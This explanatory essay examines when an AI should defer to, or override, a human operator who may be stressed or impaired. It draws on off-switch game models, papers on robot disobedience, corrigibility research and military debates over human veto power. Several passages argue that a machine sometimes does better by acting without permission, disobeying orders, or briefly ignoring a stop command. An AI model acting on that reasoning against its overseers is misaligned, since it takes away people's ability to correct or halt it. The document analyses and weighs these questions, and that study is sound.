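The correlation between two checkers' errors is zero when the errors are independent and one when both checkers are wrong on exactly the same cases. If an operator and an AI each miss one fault in ten, they both miss the same fault once in 100 cases when the correlation is zero, and about once in 24 when it is 0.36.

The counts give an error correlation of 0.36 for the colorectal videos and only 0.04 for the knee scans. The knee pair had nearly independent errors and could have gained about 14 percentage points over the AI, yet it ended up below it. The colorectal pair had less to gain and achieved about a third of it. Low error correlation increases the possible gain, but a pair achieves that gain only if someone recognises which answer is right.

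The AI in the knee study was simulated, so its errors may have been more random than a real system's. The colorectal study used a real tool, and such tools may well make mistakes on the same blurry or unusual images that people do. Designers who see almost no correlation between human and AI errors in a simulation could therefore find a higher one with a real system.

When two checkers make different errors, a statistical rule can take advantage of this without anyone having to judge whom to trust. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*,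 developed a model that combines one person's classification with a machine's, using the confidence of each. Berger and colleagues regard complementarity as well documented when a formula combines independent judgments, in contrast to the poor record when a person takes advice. A formula would also be fast in an emergency, but letting it decide takes the final say away from the operator.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that above a certain error correlation, no rule based on the two parties' answers and confidence can make the pair more accurate than its better member. It puts this limit at 0.8 when both parties are 80% accurate. But for two parties with equal accuracy *a*, the published formula reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which gives 3.2 at 80% accuracy. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula sets no limit there. It does give 0.5 when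 both parties are guessing between two options, as the paper's explanation requires, and a footnote restricts it to parties who are barely better than chance. Most useful operators and AI systems are more accurate than that.

An operator and an AI can be more accurate together than alone even when their error correlation is above the proposed threshold of 0.8. Suppose that in 100 cases, both are wrong on the same 18, and each is also wrong alone on another 2. Both are then 80% accurate, and their error correlation is 0.875. If each is less confident than the other in the two cases that it alone gets wrong, following the more confident one gives 82% accuracy. This example breaks the paper's assumptions about how confidence varies, but real operators and AI systems may break them too. The paper's image classification data still support the threshold as a rough guide, since pairs below it gained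 4.2% on average and pairs above it gained almost nothing.

### Confidence that reveals mistakes

In that example, the pair improved because each party was unsure of its wrong answers. This is called metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it is how often a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer came with more confidence than every wrong one.

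An AI can be perfectly calibrated without helping an operator decide which answers to check. If it is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer, an operator with time to check one answer in three can't use those scores to choose which.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) tested how much AI confidence helps. They showed 110 online participants three-second animations of falling dots in four colours and asked which colour was most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. Each worked with one of five AI assistants for 100 animations and learned the right answer after each one.

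Li and Steyvers also derived a formula for how well an ideal decision-maker would do. It assumes that the person is right with the same probability *c* on every case, whether or not the AI is right, and switches to the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than *c*. If the AI's accuracy is *θ* and its average confidence on right and wrong answers differs by *d* standard deviations on a log-odds scale, the final accuracy is

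*c*[*θ*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *θ*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *θ*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *r* = (logit *c* − logit *θ*)/*d* − *d*/2. The first part covers cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the second covers cases where they rightly switch to the AI's. The last column below applies this formula to each group's average accuracy before advice.

| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula's ideal |
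|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With the AI's accuracy fixed at 66%, better metacognitive sensitivity raised the final score from 67% to 78%. People also reached 78% with an AI that was only 55% accurate, slightly worse than they were on their own. They scored lower with a 66% accurate AI whose confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. An operator who can check only a few answers could therefore benefit more from an AI that is reliably unsure when it is wrong than from one that makes fewer mistakes.

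People came fairly close to the ideal, which suggests that a plain confidence number can be enough. But they had favourable conditions, with a near-perfect AUC of 0.99 and 100 rounds of immediate feedback that taught them what the numbers meant. Confidence displays had no significant effect on complementarity in the 2024 meta-analysis. Two likely reasons are that many systems' confidence was not very informative and that few participants got feedback that would have shown them how informative it was.

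An operator's own metacognitive sensitivity matters in the same way. It helps the operator keep right answers and give up wrong ones, which the endoscopists did well and the radiologists did badly. It also matters if an AI uses the operator's stated confidence to decide when to object.

### What stress would change

None of these datasets came from experiments that manipulated stress. The clinicians weren't dealing with an emergency, and the people counting dots weren't under threat. But the conditions still show what to look for.

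Stress could make the operator less accurate, leaving fewer cases where only the operator is right and more where only the AI is. It could also make the operator worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. And it could make the operator's errors more correlated with the AI's, for example if a frightened operator looks at the AI's answer before forming their own. The table shows the effect of each change when the AI is right 80% of the time. The figures are invented, and errors are treated as independent except in the row on shared errors, which uses the colorectal study's correlation of 0.36.

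| Operator | Accuracy alone | Right answers kept when the AI disagrees | Wrong answers kept when the AI disagrees | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| More errors shared with the AI | 80% | 80% | 50% | 83% |
| Worse at judging own answers | 80% | 70% | 60% | 82% |
| Less accurate | 70% | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| Less accurate and worse at judging | 70% | 70% | 60% | 75% |

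Losing 10 points of accuracy is enough to push this pair just below the AI. If the operator's self-judgment also slips, the pair ends up 5 points worse than the AI alone. Stress makes the machine's check on the operator more valuable, but it can also damage the skill the operator needs to use that check well.

There is some direct evidence that stress impairs self-judgment. In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, researchers gave 46 men either a placebo or hydrocortisone, a drug form of the stress hormone cortisol. The drug made the men worse at monitoring their own performance on a perceptual task, but did not affect that performance or make them feel stressed. If that holds for operators, neither their performance nor their own reports of stress would reveal the problem. *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* also linked acute stress to less accurate confidence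 judgments.

But *Hot metacognition*, which tested memory, found that participants as a group were no worse at judging their own memories after stress than before it, although those who reacted more strongly to the stressor were worse. The effect may therefore occur only in some people, or depend on the task. Building a system that discounts every stressed operator's confidence would be premature.

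Emergencies can also make the AI less accurate. It may have seen few similar cases in training, and ice on a sensor can give it false readings. If the AI's accuracy in the table fell to 60% in unfamiliar conditions, even the less accurate operator, at 70%, would be right more often, so choosing whom to follow based on routine tests could be a mistake. A shared cause such as bad weather would also raise the correlation between their errors by making the same cases hard for both.

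Evidence on how workload affects a human-AI pair is scarce. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians diagnosed simulated patients with or without an AI. Physicians with the AI did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than the AI alone. The results were too imprecise to show whether workload changed how much the AI helped (*p* = 0.08).

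A better experiment would randomly assign operators to a stressful or a calm version of the same task. It would record each operator's answer and confidence before the advice appears, and then the final decision. Researchers could then fill in the six counts for each group and see whether stress makes operators less accurate, more stubborn or more easily led. Those problems need different remedies, and a single figure for the pair's accuracy can't distinguish them.

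## Should the machine yield to an operator it thinks is impaired

Suppose the Black Hawk pilot rejects the valley the AI recommends, and the sensors suggest the pilot is badly stressed. The AI can accept the pilot's decision or override it. Better experiments would show how often stressed pilots are wrong, but designers would still have to decide how unreliable a pilot must be before the AI overrides them.

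### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice mathematically. A machine aims to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what they want. It is considering an action that could help or harm them, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Switching off has a value of zero.

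Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the game with an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant considers every value of the hotel to Alice from −40 to 60 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel and say yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

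Let *G* be the average gain from an action, counting harmful outcomes as zero, and *L* the average loss, counting beneficial outcomes as zero. For the hotel, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8. Acting without asking is worth *G* − *L* on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. Deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth *G*, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could turn out either way, even if the action is almost certainly good.

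The game applies to the cockpit if zero stands for staying on the pilot's chosen course. Acting then means the AI turns the helicopter into another valley without asking, while deferring means it recommends the valley and the pilot decides.

### How much human error deference can survive

Real people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should obviously not offer the toddler an off switch.

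The simplest way to add human error is to assume that the person chooses wrongly with a fixed probability *e*, however much is at stake. Deferring then earns (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*. If the action has a positive expected value, deferring beats acting only while

*e* < *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The table shows this for an action whose value is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation represents how unsure the machine is about the action.

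| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Defer to someone who is never wrong | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| Defer to someone who is wrong 5% of the time | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Defer to someone who is wrong 25% of the time | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Error rate above which acting is better | 22% | 35% |

Suppose that in two cases the AI estimates that stress has raised the pilot's error rate from 5% to 25%, and it expects the same average benefit from its plan in both. It stops deferring in the case where it is more sure of the plan. It keeps deferring in the other because, being less sure, it has more to gain from even an unreliable check.

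If a person's error rate is above zero, a sufficiently confident machine will stop asking them. In another version of Neth's example, the assistant estimates that the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. *G* is then 40.5 and *L* is 0.5, so the assistant stops asking once her error rate passes about 1.2%.

The fixed error rate is probably too harsh on people, because they should find large mistakes easier to spot than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed this in their own model, in which the human allows an action of value *U* with probability

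1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and a larger *β* means a more error-prone human. When *U* is close to zero, the human chooses almost at random, but the choice hardly matters. When *U* is large, the human is nearly always right. With such errors, the limits in the table rise from 22% to 31% and from 35% to 40%. A machine working with a pilot who is wrong 25% of the time should then defer in both cases.

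Stress might instead produce errors when they do the most harm, as when a pilot freezes at the moment of greatest danger. Deference would then fail at a lower error rate than the table suggests, so an average error rate is not enough to decide whether a machine should defer.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed for any beliefs about the action's value and separated two kinds of human error. Let *b* be the share of harmful actions that the human blocks, and *w* the share of good actions that the human wrongly blocks. Their analysis implies that deferring beats acting if

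*bL* > *wG*

The left side is the harm that the human prevents, and the right side is the benefit that the human throws away. (The condition printed in the paper contains a slip, but this version follows from its proof.)

With a standard deviation of 1, *G* is 0.70 and *L* is 0.20. An operator who blocks 95% of harmful actions but also 25% of good ones is barely worth deferring to, since the two sides are 0.19 and 0.17. One who blocks 75% of harmful actions but 5% of good ones is well worth deferring to, at 0.15 and 0.03. For a machine that expects its plan to help, an operator who refuses too much is therefore a bigger problem than one who accepts too much. In the packing experiment, a preliminary result was that stressed and hurried students said "no" too often. The task was very different, but if operators facing an AI's proposals do the same, stress will push them towards the more damaging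 error.

### When disobedience helps

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders, some of them mistaken. The robot infers from the orders what the person wants, then takes the action that best serves those wishes, even if that differs from the latest order. A robot that always obeys can never make better choices than the person giving the orders. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot that infers the person's wishes does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes errs.

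In the paper's simulations, the robot's advantage from disobeying grew as it saw more orders. The advantage was eventually larger with error-prone people than with careful ones, but it took longer to develop because a confused person's orders are poor evidence of what that person wants. This is a problem in an emergency, when the AI might have only a few orders to learn from.

The proof also requires an accurate model of the person. When Milli and colleagues left some of what mattered to the person out of the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. When they added irrelevant considerations, it obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient robot. Suppose the pilot chooses a dangerous valley because it leads to a hospital and a passenger is bleeding. An AI that didn't know about the passenger would mistake the pilot's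 informed choice for an error caused by stress.

The machine may also know things that the operator doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system. The AI knows which one the code was written for, but can't tell the human. All four combinations are equally likely.

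| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which gives an average of 1. If the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average rises to 1.75. The best AI therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though the human is perfectly rational. If the AI could tell the human which code it had, they would average 2 and the human could make every decision.

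Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make all the decisions without any loss. This is a good reason for the AI to share its evidence before it considers disobeying. But the pilot may not have time to take in all the evidence, and sharing only part of it doesn't reliably help. In some of their examples, the best AI deferred less when the parties could communicate a little.

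### The danger of a wrong diagnosis

A machine that can disobey impaired operators will also disobey some fit ones it misclassifies as impaired. In the earlier case with a standard deviation of 1, if fit operators are wrong 5% of the time and impaired ones 25%, taking control from a fit operator loses about 0.15 on average, while deferring to an impaired one loses about 0.03. The machine should therefore keep deferring unless it is at least 85% sure that the operator is impaired, and an alarm from the hypothetical stress detector raised that probability to only 11%.

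Overconfidence in its own plan makes the machine stop deferring too readily. If the machine's uncertainty about its plan should have a standard deviation of 1 but its software puts it at 0.5, the operator error rate at which it stops deferring falls from 22% to about 7%. The stress alarm also implies an error rate of about 7%, so even a correct reading of the alarm could make this machine take control.

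The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values perfectly, since a machine uncertain about those values would let people correct it. Neth considers it a serious problem that, once people can err, the machine's willingness to accept correction depends on its prior beliefs, which may be just as hard to get right. Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. A machine that listens to the pilot but remains free to choose its own action never expects to do worse by listening. This gives the pilot little protection, because the machine can attribute the pilot's objection to stress and carry on.

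A comment published with Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) argues that human error does little harm if the machine knows exactly how people err, and that the main problem is a wrong model of their errors. The reply from the essay's side agrees that this problem is severe and doubts that anyone can eliminate it.

Milli and colleagues showed that their best robot behaves differently if it has the wrong error rate for the person, but a simpler robot, which assumes whatever preferences make the person's past orders most likely, does not. For the simpler robot, a wrong error rate changes how strong the preferences seem but not which action looks best. The proof assumes that the person is equally error-prone throughout, so it doesn't cover a pilot whose judgment gets worse during the flight.

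Another safeguard is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many its model can explain. If the model explains too few, the robot concludes that the model is missing something and keeps obeying. An AI copilot could do this during the calm part of a flight, although a model that explains routine flying may still leave out what matters in a storm.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that a machine should accept human correction even if its code contains errors. According to *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, obedience to a shutdown command might depend on one small, verified piece of software rather than on all the machine's beliefs being correct. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking deference strictly above task success, so that no expected benefit could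 justify disobedience.

In the example, such a rule loses about 0.03 per decision if the operator is impaired, but prevents a loss five times as large if the operator is fit. The loss from deferring grows with the severity of the impairment. If the operator is wrong half the time, deferring yields 0.25, half as much as acting. A strict rule is hardest to defend for the toddler in the car, where the machine can be nearly certain that the person is incompetent.

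### Who should have the last word in combat

Military writers disagree about whether stress is a reason to take the final decision away from people. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a stressed operator is the least reliable safeguard against an AI's errors. When intelligence links a threat to a white van, for example, soldiers have to rely on clues such as a van's movements and timing, because nearly any white van could be harmless. Santoro argues that if those clues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers could in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition distorted by fear and fatigue.

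Either way, somebody has to choose between missing more threats and killing more civilians. Santoro wants commanders and designers to make that choice in advance, in line with doctrine and the law. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, but would not be the main safeguard on each decision to fire.

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, also argue that when an AI produces decisions faster than people can approve them, a queue forms and each delay makes the later decisions more out of date. They predict that people will cope by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without scrutiny or changing the system's settings without permission. The machine would then be making the decisions while the human only appeared to be in control. This is plausible, but Hill and Gerras offer no experiment in which removing the human led to better decisions.

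The best reply to Santoro is that operators sometimes know more than the system. His case is about an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", which is when an override adds least. A soldier who sees children climbing out of the van has new information. Santoro also argues that if a situation is too unusual for a well-trained model, a stressed person is unlikely to handle it better. But the soldier doesn't have to classify the van correctly. Noticing that something is odd and holding fire may be enough.

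Watching for failures of the whole system is also a slow way to detect a fault. If a fault raised the rate of wrongful attacks to 5%, the first wrongful attack would come after 19 others on average, and a single mistake would not prove that the system was faulty.

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, take the opposite position. They would let AI generate options but never make the decision. They would also never let it offer only one option, because a single recommendation becomes "the voice of authority". They cite a flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told crews to shut down one engine although the instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of those crews shut down the engine the checklist named, compared with a quarter of crews using a paper checklist.

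French and Lindsay also worry that people who rarely make moral decisions will become worse at them, and that nobody will take responsibility for decisions made by machines. On responsibility, Santoro replies that military law already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could do the same for the engineers and officials who build and buy AI systems.

In French and Lindsay's design, the AI would supply facts and calm reminders. They discuss the 2005 case in Haditha, Iraq, in which US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians. According to research they cite, the Marines, who had just lost a comrade, failed to notice that a car was riding too high to be full of explosives. An AI could have pointed out that the car wasn't carrying a heavy load, or reminded the Marines of the rules on when they could fire, while leaving the decision to them.

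The best objection to giving the operator a list of options is that comparing them takes time, and the operator's judgment may already have failed. French and Lindsay themselves recommend weighing the pros and cons only "where time permits". Some emergencies also have only one good answer, and a second option would distract a pilot whose jet is about to hit the ground. Whoever designs the list also still influences the decision, because an operator in a hurry may choose whatever comes first.

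The case of the USS Vincennes could support either side. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to French and Lindsay, the ship's computer misidentified the airliner as a fighter jet, and nobody in the command crew of 18 disagreed, although other data indicated a civilian aircraft. They think the computer's identification carried too much weight. Someone who shares Santoro's view could point out that the 18 people had the power to stop the attack and didn't.

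Settling the dispute requires knowing how often stressed operators would stop a wrongful attack and how often they would stop a justified one. Neither side gives these figures, so it is too early to conclude either that the human veto is useless or that it protects civilians well. There is still a good reason to keep the veto for lethal force. If killing civilians by mistake is much worse than missing a target, even an operator who blocks many justified attacks could do more good than harm.

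### Delay and a second opinion

The machine can do more than obey or take over. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) takes as its model the guide dog, which refuses an order to cross the road when a car is coming. It describes five steps for a machine to do something similar. The machine keeps a standing goal such as the person's safety, interprets the immediate order, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal or the aim of the order. If it finds a conflict, it proposes an alternative or asks for clarification, and overrides the order only if necessary.

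A guide dog can respond to a car it sees without deciding whether its owner is confused, and it can safely stand still. A helicopter can't always stop, so the AI would have to object earlier. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot recognises that a safe turn will eventually lead to a dangerous crossing, and suggests another route before making the turn. A cockpit AI that predicted where the pilot was heading could question the pilot's choice of valley while there was still room to turn round.

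Asking always takes some time. If asking costs *c*, in the same units as the action's value, deferring beats acting only while

*e* < (*L* − *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

If asking reduces the payoff by 0.1, a fifth of the average value of the AI's plan, the limit falls from 22% to 11% at a standard deviation of 1, but only from 35% to 29% at a standard deviation of 2. Avoiding a short delay can therefore justify acting without permission when the machine has good reason to be confident, but when it is unsure, asking is usually still worth the time.

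Freedman and Gleave show that in a game with many rounds, a machine told to shut down may stay on because its next idea might be better. They suggest giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the current plan but leaves the machine on so it can still help. The Autoland crew could have used something similar, since they could only cancel the whole system or leave it alone.

Calling a second person takes more time but can bring in someone whose judgment is intact. At a standard deviation of 1, deferring to a colleague who is wrong 5% of the time is worth 0.15 more than letting the AI act alone. The call is therefore worthwhile if making it reduces expected value by less than 0.15, or about 30% of the plan's expected value. A controller on the ground might answer in time about a change of route, but is very unlikely to do so when a collision is seconds away.

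Hill and Gerras point out that help is hard to find when everyone is overloaded. A second person in the cockpit may be frightened by the same storm and make the same mistake. On the Vincennes, 17 more people raised no objection.

The AI might provide the dissenting voice itself. In variations on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, a peer who rebelled could lead participants to defy the authority too. French and Lindsay suggest that an AI could do the same with a question such as "Are you sure we should be doing this?" Asking takes only a few seconds, but it could make a pilot who is right lose confidence, so the AI should give a specific reason for its doubt.

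### Rules agreed in advance

Rules written before an emergency save time during it and let people decide calmly who has authority. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a user can override a machine's refusal.

| Why the machine refuses | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| It can't carry out the order | No |
| The order endangers the user | Yes |
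| The order endangers other people or the surroundings | No |
| The order would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more important work | In an emergency |

The machine must explain its refusal, and a user who overrides it must show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability. For example, a passenger rushing to hospital could make a robot taxi take an illegal U-turn.

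Under these rules, a pilot flying alone could insist on flying into a dangerous valley, but a pilot with passengers could not. The distinction is sensible, because the passengers haven't agreed to the risk. But the scheme includes no check on whether the user is fit to accept liability, so a confused pilot may have full authority to give a terrible order. Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue before a user overrides a refusal on moral or legal grounds, which would often take too long in an emergency. They add that checking every order would be inefficient, so the machine also needs rules for when to consider refusing.

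People can also disagree about whether a refusal is a safety feature. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) describes a loss-of-control scenario in which an AI understands the system's goals better than its controller does and ignores an order because obeying would be hazardous. This AI behaves much like the guide dog, but the controller may have no quick way to tell a justified refusal from a malfunction.

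A simple rule would reduce this danger. The machine would always obey an order to stop, but could refuse an order to act if its instruments showed that the action would harm other people. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces similar rules for the AI model Claude, which is meant to avoid undermining people's ability to correct it or shut it down, and to prefer conservative options to drastic action of its own. For a weapon, this would mean that either the human or the machine could prevent an attack but neither could launch one alone. However, they would miss more real threats, which could get soldiers killed.

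The rule works less well in flight, where stopping the machine can be the dangerous choice. A confused pilot who orders the AI to abandon a recovery may fly into the ground. Pilots could agree before take-off that the AI may ignore such an order for a few seconds when its instruments show a crash is imminent. The AI would be following a decision the pilot made while calm, and it would not have to diagnose stress. But if the terrain map were wrong, a clear-headed pilot would have to wait those few seconds for the AI to obey. Letting the pilot cancel at any time would remove that delay but would also let a confused pilot stop a necessary recovery, so whoever writes the rule has to choose which risk to accept.
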